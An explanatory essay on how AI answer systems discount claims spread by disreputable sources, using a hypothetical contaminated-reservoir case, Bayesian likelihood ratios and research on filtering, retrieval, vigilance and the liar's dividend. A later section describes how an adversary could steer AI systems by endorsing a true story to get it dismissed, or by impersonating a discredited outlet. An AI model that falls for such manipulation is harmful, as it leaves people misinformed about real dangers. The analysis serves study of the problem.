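# When disreputable sources spread true claims: discounting by source in AI answers

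## Claims, the people who spread them and how an AI answer is built

Applying a source discount means believing a claim less because of who says or spreads it. People do this all the time, and it usually serves them well. For example, a landlord's account of why the heating failed deserves less trust than the plumber's. AI systems that answer questions from the public do it too, partly because their developers want to keep propaganda out of the answers. The practice causes problems when a well-supported claim is also useful to dishonest people.

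Residents of a hypothetical town notice a chemical smell in their tap water, send samples to a laboratory and publish the results, which show an industrial solvent in the water from the local reservoir. A week later, the state broadcaster of a hostile country runs the story as proof that the government poisons its own people, and several hundred fake accounts spread the clip. A newcomer to the town then asks an AI system, "Is the water contaminated?" By now, most pages that mention the solvent come from the broadcaster or from accounts that copy it. The system could report the laboratory results or say that the story is part of a foreign influence campaign. The second answer is accurate but doesn't tell the newcomer whether the water is safe to drink.

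On February 3, 2023, a train derailment near East Palestine, Ohio, released toxic chemicals and raised fears of poisoned drinking water. Anonymous pro-Russian Twitter accounts soon took up the accident, according to *Pro-Russia tweets fuel lies about Ohio train disaster* (2023), an Associated Press report published by the Los Angeles Times. The accounts claimed without evidence that the authorities were lying about the spill, and circulated unverified maps of widespread pollution and unconfirmed stories of mass animal deaths. The spill was real, and there were real grounds for worry about the water. Nobody could have separated these facts from the unverified maps by checking which accounts had posted them, since the same accounts posted both.

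### Originators, witnesses and amplifiers

An originator is the person or body that first makes a claim or produces the evidence for it. The originators of the solvent claim are the residents and their laboratory. The broadcaster and the fake accounts are amplifiers, meaning actors who spread a claim that others originated. They are disreputable amplifiers because they have a record of deliberate deception or a strong motive for it. They took no samples, and everything they know about the water came from the residents, so they add only a larger audience.

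Now suppose one resident also says she saw a tanker emptying its load into the reservoir at night. She has no photograph or sample, so she is a witness whose word is the evidence. How far to believe her depends on her eyesight, her honesty and any grudge against the haulage firm. Philosophers disagree about when, if ever, a person's word alone can justify a hearer's belief, which is the central problem according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006). Reductionists hold that the hearer needs support from elsewhere, such as a memory of how often speakers of this kind have been right. Anti-reductionists treat testimony as a source of justification in its own right. On either view, learning that this witness has lied about tankers before is a reason to believe her less, so applying a source discount to her word is ordinary caution.

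An organization's role can change from one claim to the next. If the broadcaster sends a crew that reports dead fish on the shore, it becomes a witness about the fish, and its record of deception matters again. If a local newspaper pays for a second laboratory test, it is producing evidence.

Philosophers disagree about whether repetition alone can ever count as evidence. Alvin Goldman argued that a novice faced with disagreeing experts should not simply count how many take each side, relying on the principle that opinions which depend on one another add no weight beyond the first. Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that this principle does not always hold, and that its failure matters for how we should treat rumours. Coady's view fits the case of a careful neighbour who passes on only the rumours she finds credible. Her repeating a rumour is slight evidence for it because she has done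 some filtering, whereas fake accounts working from a script do none.

### Where a source discount can enter an answer

A chatbot produces a reply in several steps, and different people control different steps. A system's answer policy is the set of rules, trained habits and filters that determine how it treats a kind of question, and it may have no single author.

The earliest step is choosing the training data. A language model learns from a vast collection of text, mostly web pages, and developers first discard much of the raw material. They commonly use lists of blocked web addresses, as *From Data to Device* (2026), a description of a small German model, notes. In *TildeOpen LLM*, Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) describe how they also filtered by topic to keep Russian state propaganda out of a model trained on 34 European languages at the Latvian company Tilde. They first removed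 domains on public and custom blacklists, including outlets under EU sanctions, whose removal they regard as a legal obligation. Then they sorted the remaining Russian-language documents into 200 clusters by topic and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters. About 5% of the Russian documents were removed.

The argument for that second cut has some force. Russian law punishes public opposition to the war in Ukraine with up to 15 years in prison, so Russian-language writing about the war over-represents the state's view, regardless of who wrote a particular piece. But the method deletes a dissident's forum post along with a propagandist's article if both fall into the same cluster, and Bergmanis and colleagues concede that they risk losing nuances of public discussion. Training a second model for comparison would have cost too much, so the cut's effect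 on the answers is unknown.

How much such filters remove depends on the language. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) counted state media pages in a large public collection of training text. These made up between 0.2% and 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl but 17.8% of the Uyghur pages, so a filter that dropped them all would remove a much larger share of the Uyghur text. "State media" is also a broad category. The BBC counts as independent state media, while Al Jazeera and Voice of America are both labelled "state controlled". The labels record who controls an outlet, and Li and colleagues did not assess whether its articles are true.

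Most current chatbots can also search the web. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, the model determines from the prompt whether to search, receives the results, searches again if necessary and then writes a reply with citations. If it does not search, it answers the newcomer from training data that may be older than the laboratory report.

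If the model does search, filters can remove pages before it reads them. Developers who use OpenAI's search tool can allow or block up to 100 domains. One sample in OpenAI's *Web search* limits a question about a diabetes drug to five medical and government sites and blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia. That is sensible enough for a drug, but a similar filter on the water question would hide the broadcaster's clip, and the residents' results too if they had posted them on Reddit. Such a filter is an outlet list, meaning a list of websites or publishers to block, rank lower or label regardless of what a particular article says.

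Operators have a reason to filter sources. Li and colleagues asked four language models 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, and retrieving a country's state media shifted the answers toward that country's claims. Retrieval from state media lowered agreement with Wikipedia in 8 of 16 set-ups and raised it in 2. Retrieval from Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8, which is less impressive because Wikipedia was also the answer key. The models, which included GPT-4o, were old by 2026, so the effects may differ in size in newer systems.

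Ranking is a softer kind of filter. Search tools such as the one described in Anthropic's *Web search and web fetch* return results in order, and a page far down the list may never reach the model. Developers can also weight the results after retrieval. *ConflictScore* (2026), a method for measuring how models handle contradictory documents, treats all documents equally, but it was also tested with a model first rating each document's trustworthiness. The score on a truthfulness test went from 85.03 to 85.19, which is too small a gain to draw conclusions from.

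Developers can also shape an answer through the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question. According to Anthropic's guide, they can use it to make Claude search more or less readily. They can also use it to influence which sources a model trusts. OpenAI's documentation includes a sample research request with an instruction to prioritise reliable sources, listing peer-reviewed research, health organisations, regulators and drug companies' earnings reports. A chatbot with a similar line in its system prompt might pass over the residents' laboratory report only because it belongs to none of those categories.

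The model also tends to give some sources more weight than others. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) isolates the effect of source credibility, the trust placed in whoever a message comes from, by giving models conflicting facts that are equally plausible. *The SMeL Test* (2025) includes a task in which the only page with an answer is untrustworthy, and the model should decline to answer rather than copy it. Under that rule, a model that had only the broadcaster's page about the reservoir would answer "I don't know" rather than "the story is false".

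The wording of a reply can turn a judgment about a claim into one about the people who spread it. In January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT denied that it had happened. Perplexity, an AI search service, replied that credible reporting did not support the question's premise and that any sensational claims "likely originate from misinformation", as Columbia Journalism Review recounts in *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". Two days after the raid, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT, which searched the web and answered correctly. They concluded that the problem was inconsistent decisions about when to search. Besides wrongly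 rejecting the premise, Perplexity's reply offered an explanation of why other people believed it, which discounted their sources without identifying any.

Readers see little of this. According to OpenAI's documentation, a model often consults more sources than it cites, and developers have to request the full list. A page that a filter removed appears in neither the citations nor the full list, and a document that the model's developers deleted before training leaves no visible trace in the reply.

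### Prior, odds and likelihood ratio

Judging whether a discount is justified requires a way to calculate how much an observation should change a belief. Bayes' theorem, from probability theory, provides one, and the simple example of a sore throat shows how it works.

Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients who come to a clinic with a sore throat have a strep infection. Before any test, the probability that a given patient has strep is 20%. This is the prior probability. Odds express the same thing by comparing the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so here they are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The clinic's test comes out positive for 90% of patients with strep and for 5% of patients without it. The likelihood ratio is how probable an observation is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For a positive test that is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18.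 Updating, which means revising the belief in light of the result, takes one multiplication:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = 1/4 × 18 = 4.5

Odds of 4.5 to 1 correspond to a probability of 4.5 / 5.5, or about 82%. Counting patients gives the same figure. Out of 1,000 patients, the test is positive for 180 of the 200 who have strep and 40 of the 800 who don't, so 180 of the 220 who test positive, or about 82%, have strep.

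A likelihood ratio above 1 raises belief, one below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. A negative test has a ratio of 0.10 / 0.95, about 0.11, and brings the probability of strep down to under 3%. If patients with and without strep are equally likely to arrive by bus, the ratio is 1, and the doctor learns nothing about strep from knowing that a patient took the bus. A second nurse who reads the same test strip and agrees that it is positive does not supply another factor of 18, because once the first nurse has read it correctly, the second would agree whether or not the patient has strep.

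In these terms, a source discount is a likelihood ratio below 1 attached to the fact that a certain actor says or spreads the claim. Anyone who discounts the reservoir story because of the broadcaster is committed to the view that the broadcaster was less likely to run it if the solvent is there than if the water is clean.

### Discernment and the two errors

An AI system can fail the newcomer by repeating a falsehood or by dismissing a truth. If the water is clean, repeating the broadcaster's claim spreads it further and leads the town to buy bottled water. Dismissing the claim when the water is contaminated leaves people drinking solvent. A more suspicious system will repeat fewer falsehoods, but it will also dismiss more truths unless its suspicion falls mainly on false claims.

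Discernment is the gap between how much people believe true claims and how much they believe false ones. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, calculate it as the average accuracy rating that people give to true news minus the average they give to false news. Other researchers use the share of headlines that people believe. If a reader believes 80% of true headlines and 30% of false ones, discernment is 50 points. If the reader becomes warier of everything and those figures drop to 60% and 10%, discernment is still 50 points, although the reader now believes fewer true headlines as well as fewer false ones.

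People already tend to be wary of news. Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 experimental articles with 194,438 participants and found that people told true news from false news fairly well, but were somewhat better at rating false news as false than at rating true news as true. They infer that discernment could improve more by getting people to accept true news than by getting them to reject false news. Fact-checkers had already caught the false items, so these may have been easier to spot. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* calls the tendency to rate news as false distrust and the opposite tendency naivety. It scores both alongside discernment because two interventions can improve discernment equally but in different ways.

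DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, measured what happens to readers when an AI system dismisses true claims. They showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true, and gave some participants fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, a now long-outdated model. ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true ones, it called 3 true and 4 false, and was unsure about 13. Participants who saw its verdicts showed no better discernment than those who saw none, and belief in the four true headlines it had called false fell by about 13 percentage points. Fact-checks by humans raised discernment by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines.

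## What it tells you that a dishonest actor is spreading a claim

People who dismiss the reservoir story because a hostile broadcaster runs it usually have an argument like this in mind:

1. The broadcaster has a record of falsehood.
2. So most of what it spreads is false.
3. It is spreading the solvent story.
4. So the solvent story is probably false.

The argument is persuasive, and its conclusion is often right. But each of its four premises needs more support than it usually gets, and even if all four are true, the broadcaster's involvement may not be a reason for anyone to believe the story less.

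### Checking the argument line by line

A record of falsehood is hard to establish because fact-checkers, who compile many of these records, tend to pick claims that look wrong or are causing trouble. Suppose a team examines 50 of the broadcaster's stories and finds 45 false. That doesn't make 90% of the broadcaster's output false, because the team never looked at the football results, the weather or the routine trade reports. A useful record would cover a fair sample of the relevant kind of story, which here means stories about the failures of foreign governments.

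Even a proven deceiver may spread mostly true claims. In *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance*, Fang, Hawkins and colleagues point out that strategic actors often mislead by withholding details, without saying anything false. In their example, an investigator funded by a drug company truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not. The investigator is being deceptive, but it would be a mistake to conclude that no patients improved. The sensible response to such a source is to look for what it left out.

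The broadcaster's segment contains at least two claims: that the water contains solvent, and that the government put it there on purpose. The first came from the residents and their laboratory, while the broadcaster made up the second. Its record counts heavily against the second claim, for which it offers only its word. If people treat both claims as a single "poisoning story", they will also discount the one backed by measurements.

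The last line treats the solvent story as a random pick from everything the broadcaster airs. That would be fair if we knew nothing else about the story, but we know that a laboratory tested the water.

Two fallacies are easy to commit here. The association fallacy is to conclude that two things which share one property must share another. For example, someone might reason that because the residents and the dishonest broadcaster both say the water is contaminated, the residents must also be dishonest, or working for the broadcaster. The genetic fallacy is to accept or reject a claim solely because of its origin, such as rejecting the laboratory's figures because a campaigner with a grudge against the water company paid for the test. Dismissing the solvent claim because of the broadcaster makes even less sense, since the claim didn't originate there.

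A fallacious argument can still be useful evidence. *Bad logic, but good statistics* (Cook, 2011) describes arguments that attack the speaker as "bad logic, but good (Bayesian) statistics". A doctor is more likely than an accountant to be right about medicine, so knowing who is speaking gives us a reasonable starting point, which we should then revise with data. Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, likewise see the Bayesian approach's ability to represent a source's reliability as a strength, since traditional ways of evaluating arguments leave it out. Ordinary people seem fairly good at judging such arguments. The experiment in *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* found them extremely sensitive to whether the evidence in an argument is relevant.

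Cook also writes that a statement is more likely to be false if it comes from an unreliable source. That is right when the comparison is with a more reliable source, since the solvent claim is less credible from the broadcaster alone than from a water inspector alone. But the broadcaster's support doesn't necessarily make the claim less credible than it would have been if the broadcaster had kept quiet. It does so only if its likelihood ratio is below 1, which a poor record doesn't guarantee.

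### The base rate

The base rate of falsehood is the share of false claims in the whole group of comparable claims, whoever spreads them. Suppose that 70% of claims about poisoned public water are false. Of the ones that the broadcaster spreads, 60% are false. It fits the argument above, since most of what it spreads is false. But the odds that a comparable claim is true are 30 to 70, and the odds for a claim with the broadcaster's support are 40 to 60, so the likelihood ratio is

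(40/60) / (30/70) ≈ 1.6

The broadcaster's support is therefore mild evidence that a claim is true. People who believe a claim less on learning that 60% of the broadcaster's claims are false are making a mistake, because they haven't compared that figure with the 70% base rate.

The opposite error is also possible. If 90% of comparable claims are true but only 80% of those in a tabloid are, the tabloid's support has a likelihood ratio of (80/20) / (90/10), or about 0.44. The tabloid deserves a discount even though four in five of its stories are true.

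The fair comparison for the solvent story is between the laboratory-backed claims that the broadcaster spreads and those it doesn't. Claims with laboratory results behind them are presumably true more often than rumours, whoever repeats them, so it would be unfair to compare the broadcaster's whole output, rumours included, with laboratory-backed claims in general.

### Three amplifiers

The calculation depends on the share of true claims that the amplifier spreads and the share of false claims that it spreads. Suppose 1,000 claims would help a hostile state if people believed them, and 300 are true and 700 are false. Before considering who is spreading a particular claim, the probability that it is true is 30%.

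A fabricator mostly invents its claims or takes them from other fabricators. It spreads 10% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. An indifferent amplifier spreads whatever is useful without checking it, which amounts to 20% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones. A third actor prefers damaging truths, perhaps because they survive scrutiny and reputable newspapers repeat them. It spreads 40% of the true claims and 20% of the false ones.

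| Amplifier | True claims it spreads | False claims it spreads | Likelihood ratio | Belief after its support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricator | 30 of 300 | 210 of 700 | 0.33 | 12.5% |
| Indifferent | 60 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 1 | 30% |
| Prefers damaging truths | 120 of 300 | 140 of 700 | 2 | 46% |

All three actors spread more falsehoods than truths, so the four-line argument applies to each of them. Its conclusion is correct each time, because 12.5%, 30% and 46% are all below one half. But only the fabricator's support makes the claim less credible, lowering its probability of being true from 30% to 12.5%. The indifferent amplifier's support leaves the probability at 30%, and support from the amplifier that prefers damaging truths raises it to 46%, even though 54% of what that amplifier spreads is false.

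The last two amplifiers have each spread 140 falsehoods, so a fact-checker who counts only debunked stories will give them identical records. To tell them apart, the fact-checker would also have to count the true claims each one spread and the true claims it passed over. An actor may also behave differently by subject, inventing stories about vaccines but picking real ones about police violence.

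These figures apply to someone who knows only that the amplifier is spreading the claim. Direct evidence, such as the laboratory results, can make that fact irrelevant.

A system that lowers its belief in claims the fabricator spreads must also slightly raise its belief in claims the fabricator ignores. The fabricator ignores 90% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones, so the probability that a useful claim is true should rise from 30% to about 36% when the fabricator ignores it. A system that makes only the downward adjustment will be too sceptical on average.

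In a passage quoted by Econlib (2011), the rationality writer Eliezer Yudkowsky uses the likelihood-ratio test to argue that the many embarrassing people who believe in flying saucers can be evidence against aliens only if aliens would suppress flying-saucer cults, making them rarer than in a world without aliens. *Reversed stupidity sometimes provides useful information* accepts the main point but adds that bad believers can weaken other evidence. Suppose a respected Mormon archaeologist reports that the Zulus descend from Australian Aboriginal people. Her report deserves attention because the claim is surprising and she has no obvious reason to want it to be true. If it then emerges that many Mormons read this claim into their scripture, her report loses most of its value as evidence. Confidence in the claim falls back towards its level before she published, but not below it.

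The same thing can happen at the reservoir. Dozens of anonymous posts reading "my tap water smells too" are some evidence of contamination. They become much weaker evidence once people learn that the broadcaster runs hundreds of fake accounts, because those accounts would have posted the same thing whatever was in the water. A real neighbour who posted anonymously becomes less credible through no fault of their own, but the laboratory results remain as credible as before, provided that people can confirm they came from the laboratory.

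Hearing a claim should make you believe it less than you did before only if the source is more likely to make it when it is false than when it is true. A pathological liar who knows the facts and always denies them is such a source, and is as informative as an honest witness once the listener has worked out the pattern. Careless or biased people aren't informative in this way. There are a million ways to get something wrong, as *Reversed stupidity is not intelligence* puts it, so nobody can find the truth just by negating their conclusions.

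### A model of the speaker's motives

The rates in the table are made up. A way to derive such rates from what a speaker wants comes from Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. Vigilance here means judging how far to trust what someone says. Their model deals with advice, where a speaker recommends an action and a listener decides whether to take it. The speaker values the listener's action *a* according to

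R_joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

R_L is what the action is worth to the listener, and R_S is what it is worth to the speaker. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures the speaker's benevolence. When λ is 1, the speaker cares only about the listener, and when it is 0, only about personal gain.

The model works in two stages. First, the speaker imagines a naive listener who takes every statement literally, and favours the remarks most likely to lead that listener to a rewarding action. Then the real, vigilant listener uses what they know about the speaker's benevolence and incentives to estimate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that the speaker would say this if the action were good for the listener, divided by the probability if it were not.

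For example, a salesman with a benevolence of 0.2 might earn a bonus worth 1 for each customer he signs up for a credit card. If the card is worth 1 to the customer, his joint reward is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1. If the card is worth nothing to the customer, his reward is still 0.8. He has almost as much reason to recommend a worthless card as a good one, so his recommendation carries little information. For a close friend with a benevolence of 0.9 and the same bonus, the two rewards are 1 and 0.1, so the recommendation carries a lot of information.

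Oktar and colleagues simulated a listener choosing among three actions. When the listener believed the speaker was purely self-interested, the speaker's recommendation did not change the listener's belief. The recommendation had a likelihood ratio of 1, as a claim from the indifferent amplifier does.

*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) reaches a similar result from a different set-up. A receiver gets a report either from a truthful sender or from a strategic one who imitates the truthful sender but chooses signals to suit a purpose. The receiver should weigh the report as a mixture of the two possibilities. Suppose an honest water test is as accurate as the strep test, reporting solvent 90% of the time when it is there and 5% of the time when it isn't. A positive report then raises belief that the solvent is there from 30% to 89%. If there is an even chance that the sender is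 strategic and always reports solvent, the probability of a positive report is 95% when the solvent is there and 52.5% when it isn't. The likelihood ratio falls from 18 to 1.8, and belief reaches only 44%. If the sender is 90% likely to be strategic, belief reaches only 32%. Distrust of a sender who would report solvent in any case can leave the report with no weight as evidence, but it can't turn the report into evidence that the water is clean.

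Oktar and colleagues tested their model on 77 American adults, who rated a credit card recommended by a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner. The participants then imagined that this person would receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Larger bonuses lowered the ratings, but less so when participants saw the recommender as more caring. With strangers, the ratings fell below the neutral midpoint, so participants were treating the recommendation as a sign that the card might be bad for them. The simulation had not covered that possibility. This inference isn't necessarily irrational, since a company might pay the biggest bonuses for the cards that nobody wants.

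A later version of the work, *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025), added two settings, house purchases and medical prescriptions, and had 626 participants in its first experiment and 555 in its second. In the first, average ratings followed the model closely in all three settings. But a much cruder rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from the speaker's benevolence, explained about as much of the variation in ratings as the model did (about 32%). So that experiment couldn't show that people reason as the model describes.

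The second experiment could distinguish the model from the subtraction rule because it tied the speaker's gain to the listener's. For example, speaker and listener split the card bonus equally, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. Larger incentives made people trust the advice more, which the model predicts but the subtraction rule does not. The researchers excluded 83 people who hadn't understood that the gains were linked, so the result describes only people who had.

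This matters for the reservoir because the whole case for a discount is often that the broadcaster has a motive. The discount should depend on whether that motive is equally strong when the story is false. If the broadcaster profits from any frightening story, its support is weak evidence. If it loses viewers when its stories are debunked, and true scandals spread further, its interests partly favor the truth, and it will behave more like the amplifier that prefers damaging truths. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses this model to test AI systems and starts from the same premise, that neither blind trust nor complete dismissal works with a mixture of honest and deceptive sources.

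### The case for starting with the source

It is still reasonable to look at the source first. Most people who see the reservoir story have only a few minutes for it and can't test the water. Many claims also come with nothing to test. If an anonymous official tells the broadcaster that ministers knew about the solvent for a year, the only evidence is the word of the official and of the broadcaster that vouches for them. The broadcaster's record is then probably the most useful thing anyone can find out.

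A source's motives deserve some weight too. Watson and Morgan (2024) report in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?* that a competitive incentive in their experiment favoured dishonest advice and reduced the influence of social information. Someone who ignored the competition would have trusted the advice too much.

There is also good reason to expect that many disreputable outlets behave like the fabricator. True stories that damage a government tend to reach reputable newspapers, which have reporters and lawyers to check them. If a story has been around for weeks and only the broadcaster carries it, it probably comes from a pool with few true stories. But most of the evidence here is that the newspapers haven't reported the story, which is informative only if they would have heard of it and looked into it. That isn't a safe assumption for a story about a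 small town's tap water.

The best-known evidence for checking the source first comes from Wineburg and McGrew's *Lateral Reading* (2017). They watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites while thinking aloud. In one task, participants had up to five minutes to evaluate each of two pages on school bullying, both from official-looking sites. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the world's largest professional organisation of paediatricians, with 64,000 members. The other belonged to the American College of Pediatricians, which broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples and has an estimated 200 to 500 members.

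Wineburg and McGrew scored each participant's conclusion about a site from 0 to 2. For the College's site, the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Every fact-checker rated the Academy's site as more reliable, while the students overwhelmingly chose the College's. The historians and students mostly read vertically, staying on the site and judging it by features such as its logo. The fact-checkers read laterally. They left the site after a quick scan and, according to Stanford News (2017), opened a series of new tabs to read about it on other sites. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's landing page before searching for the organisation's name.

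The study is small, but the differences are large, and the method takes little enough effort for anyone to use. However, the scores measured whether participants judged the *organisations* correctly, not whether they ended up with more accurate beliefs about bullying, so the study can't show how far a bad verdict on a website should lower belief in a particular statement on it. The fact-checker who left after eight seconds also came back about a minute and twenty seconds later to read the College's article, and by then knew what kind of slant to look for.

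Lateral reading is a good way to decide what to check and how hard to check it. A reader who learns that an oil company paid for an article on climate has reason to look for a second source before relying on the article's pie chart, but the payment doesn't show that the chart is wrong. Similarly, an article published by AFT (2017), an American teachers' union, says that information on websites which commercial or political interests run behind a neutral front isn't necessarily false, but that readers should know who is behind it.

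The argument from limited time is also weaker for an AI system than for a person. A system that can search the web may be able to find the broadcaster's clip, trace it to the residents' post and open the laboratory report in less time than the fact-checkers had for one page. Lack of time is therefore rarely a good reason to stop at the broadcaster's name, though lack of access may be if the report is behind a paywall or was never online.

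### An amplifier that knows the rule

In the model by Oktar and colleagues, the speaker plans for a listener who believes everything. The strategic sender in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* targets only receivers who take reports at face value. Suspicious listeners can detect both kinds of manipulation because neither manipulator plans for suspicion. A government that studies how AI systems answer questions would plan for it.

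Suppose the popular AI systems treat the broadcaster as a fabricator and lower a claim's probability from 30% to 12.5% when the broadcaster endorses it. Suppose also that the solvent came from a factory secretly owned by the broadcaster's own government, which wants people to stop talking about the water. The government can have the broadcaster run the story in its crudest form, with invented deaths and a doctored photograph, and have the fake accounts repeat it until their posts dominate the search results. Because the broadcaster endorsed the story, the AI systems then report that it is foreign propaganda, even though the water really is contaminated.

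If it does this often, the discount stops being accurate. Suppose the broadcaster endorses enough inconvenient truths that it spreads 30% of the true claims as well as 30% of the false ones. Its support then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and belief should stay at 30%, but a system that still uses the old figures will lower it to 12.5%. If the broadcaster goes on to spread 40% of the true claims, its support should raise belief to 36%, but the system will still lower it.

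Updating the figures solves the problem only briefly. If the systems learn that the broadcaster's support has become a sign of truth, the broadcaster can go back to endorsing the falsehoods it wants people to believe. Any fixed rule that moves belief in a predictable direction lets the broadcaster push belief where it likes. In the simplest version of this game, where the broadcaster loses nothing by endorsing a claim and the whole audience follows one rule, the only rule it can't exploit is to give its support no weight.

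Endorsing a true claim to bury it is risky, because many viewers believe the broadcaster, and others will hear about the solvent for the first time and look for the laboratory report. The trick makes more sense once a story is already well known, when extra publicity matters less. Outsiders would also find it hard to distinguish from ordinary propaganda, so there is little basis for estimating how often anyone does it.

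Impersonating the broadcaster is cheaper. A local haulage firm that dumped the solvent could buy a few hundred crude accounts, make them look like the broadcaster's and use them to promote the story. A rule that discounts whatever those accounts spread would then protect the firm, without any involvement from the broadcaster. People would struggle to correct for such impersonation unaided. In *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2026), learners guessed the size and position of a rectangle from clues whose providers had different intentions, and showed limits in how well they reasoned about deliberately misleading clues.

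### When the accused calls a true story misinformation

The simplest way to exploit a source discount is for the person a story embarrasses to call it misinformation, which requires no accounts. The advantage liars gain from public worry about fake news is called the liar's dividend. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) measured it in five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between 2021 and 2022.

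Participants read about, or in some groups watched, one of four real scandals in which a politician had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. The politicians were two Democrats and two Republicans, none of whom was in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, some participants then saw no response from the politician, while others read a rebuttal, written by the researchers, that falsely called the story misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed political opponents and urged supporters to back them.

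When the scandal was reported in text, both rebuttals raised support for the politician. Pooled across the experiments, the gain was 0.17 standard deviations for the appeal to uncertainty and 0.21 for the attack on opponents. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who read a rebuttal. Even people from the other party became somewhat more supportive. The rebuttals mostly failed when the scandal was shown on video. Only one of four tests found a clear gain, for the attack on opponents in November 2022, just after the midterm elections.

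The results for belief are weaker than those for support. Three of the experiments that compared a rebuttal with silence found no significant change in whether people believed the story. Schiff and colleagues suspected that their question was ambiguous, so in the last experiment they asked whether the politician "really said" the words. In that experiment, 44% believed it after no response, compared with 36% after the appeal to uncertainty and 35% after the attack on opponents. This question is better, but the result comes from a single experiment.

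It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the word "misinformation". In one experiment, politicians who called the story misinformation gained more support than those who apologised, but not significantly more than those who simply denied it. Ordinary denial may therefore explain much of the dividend.

These experiments are only indirect evidence about the source discount. They show that someone with an obvious motive to lie can gain by attacking a true story, and can probably make some people doubt it. But participants were never told that a disreputable actor was spreading the story, so the experiments did not measure how that information affects belief. The attack on opponents comes closest, since it encourages people to judge the story by who benefits from it. The experiments also did not include AI systems, which might be more or less easily swayed than survey respondents.

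The haulage firm that polluted the reservoir would also have an easier job than these politicians. Their rebuttals were false, and in one of the experiments a fact-check that rejected the rebuttal wiped out the small gain in support. The firm can say that a hostile state broadcaster and hundreds of fake accounts are pushing the contamination story, and a fact-checker would have to rate that statement true.

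## When the evidence can be judged without trusting anyone who spreads it

A newcomer who has read the laboratory report can agree with the haulage firm that a hostile broadcaster is pushing the story and still conclude that the water contains solvent. The broadcaster got the story from that report, so the broadcaster's interest gives her no further information about the water.

### Screening off

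Probability theory has an exact term for this. Evidence E screens off a fact A from a claim H if learning A, after E, leaves the probability of H unchanged:

P(H | E, A) = P(H | E)

The vertical bar means "given". The same condition in terms of likelihood ratios is that A has a ratio of exactly 1 among the cases where E already holds:

P(A | E, H) / P(A | E, not H) = 1

A may still be strong evidence on its own. For example, the second nurse's reading of the strep test would be strong evidence for someone who hadn't seen the strip.

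Someone who knows only that a respected chemist thinks the water is contaminated should still want to see her data, but someone who has the data and can follow them has little left to learn from her reputation. Her opinion was evidence because it was presumably based on the data, which that reader can now examine directly. Her reputation still matters a little because an experienced chemist is more likely to know about problems that the report leaves out, such as a solvent that leaches from a certain kind of sample bottle.

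### Adding a laboratory result

In the earlier calculation, a claim of this kind had a 30% probability of being true before anyone considered who was spreading it. Suppose the laboratory's method finds solvent in 80% of contaminated supplies and wrongly reports it in 4% of clean ones. A positive result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.80 / 0.04 = 20, and the odds become 3/7 × 20 ≈ 8.6, which is a probability of about 90%.

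The broadcaster's support for the claim had a likelihood ratio of 1/3 for the fabricator, 1 for the indifferent amplifier and 2 for the one that prefers damaging truths. The reader should also multiply by the broadcaster's ratio if its choice to support the claim is independent evidence about the water, but not if it only reacted to the published result.

| Amplifier | Belief from its support alone | With the result, if its choice is independent evidence | With the result, if it only reacted to the result |
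|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricator | 12.5% | 74% | 90% |
| Indifferent | 30% | 90% | 90% |
| Prefers damaging truths | 46% | 94% | 90% |

Counting towns shows why the last column doesn't vary. Suppose such a rumour is going round in 1,000 towns, 300 with contaminated water and 700 with clean water. The laboratory reports solvent in 240 of the contaminated towns and 28 of the clean ones, so 240 of its 268 positive reports, or 90%, are right. Now the fabricator reads all 268 and broadcasts the half that would frighten viewers most. It has only the same reports as everyone else, so it can't tell which 28 are false alarms. It therefore picks about 120 real cases and 14 false alarms, and 90% of what it broadcasts is still right. The share would be the same if it broadcast one report in ten.

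The right answer would be 74% only if the fabricator broadcast 10% of the real cases (24) and 30% of the false alarms (about 8). To broadcast false alarms at a higher rate than real cases, it would need information about the water that isn't in the report.

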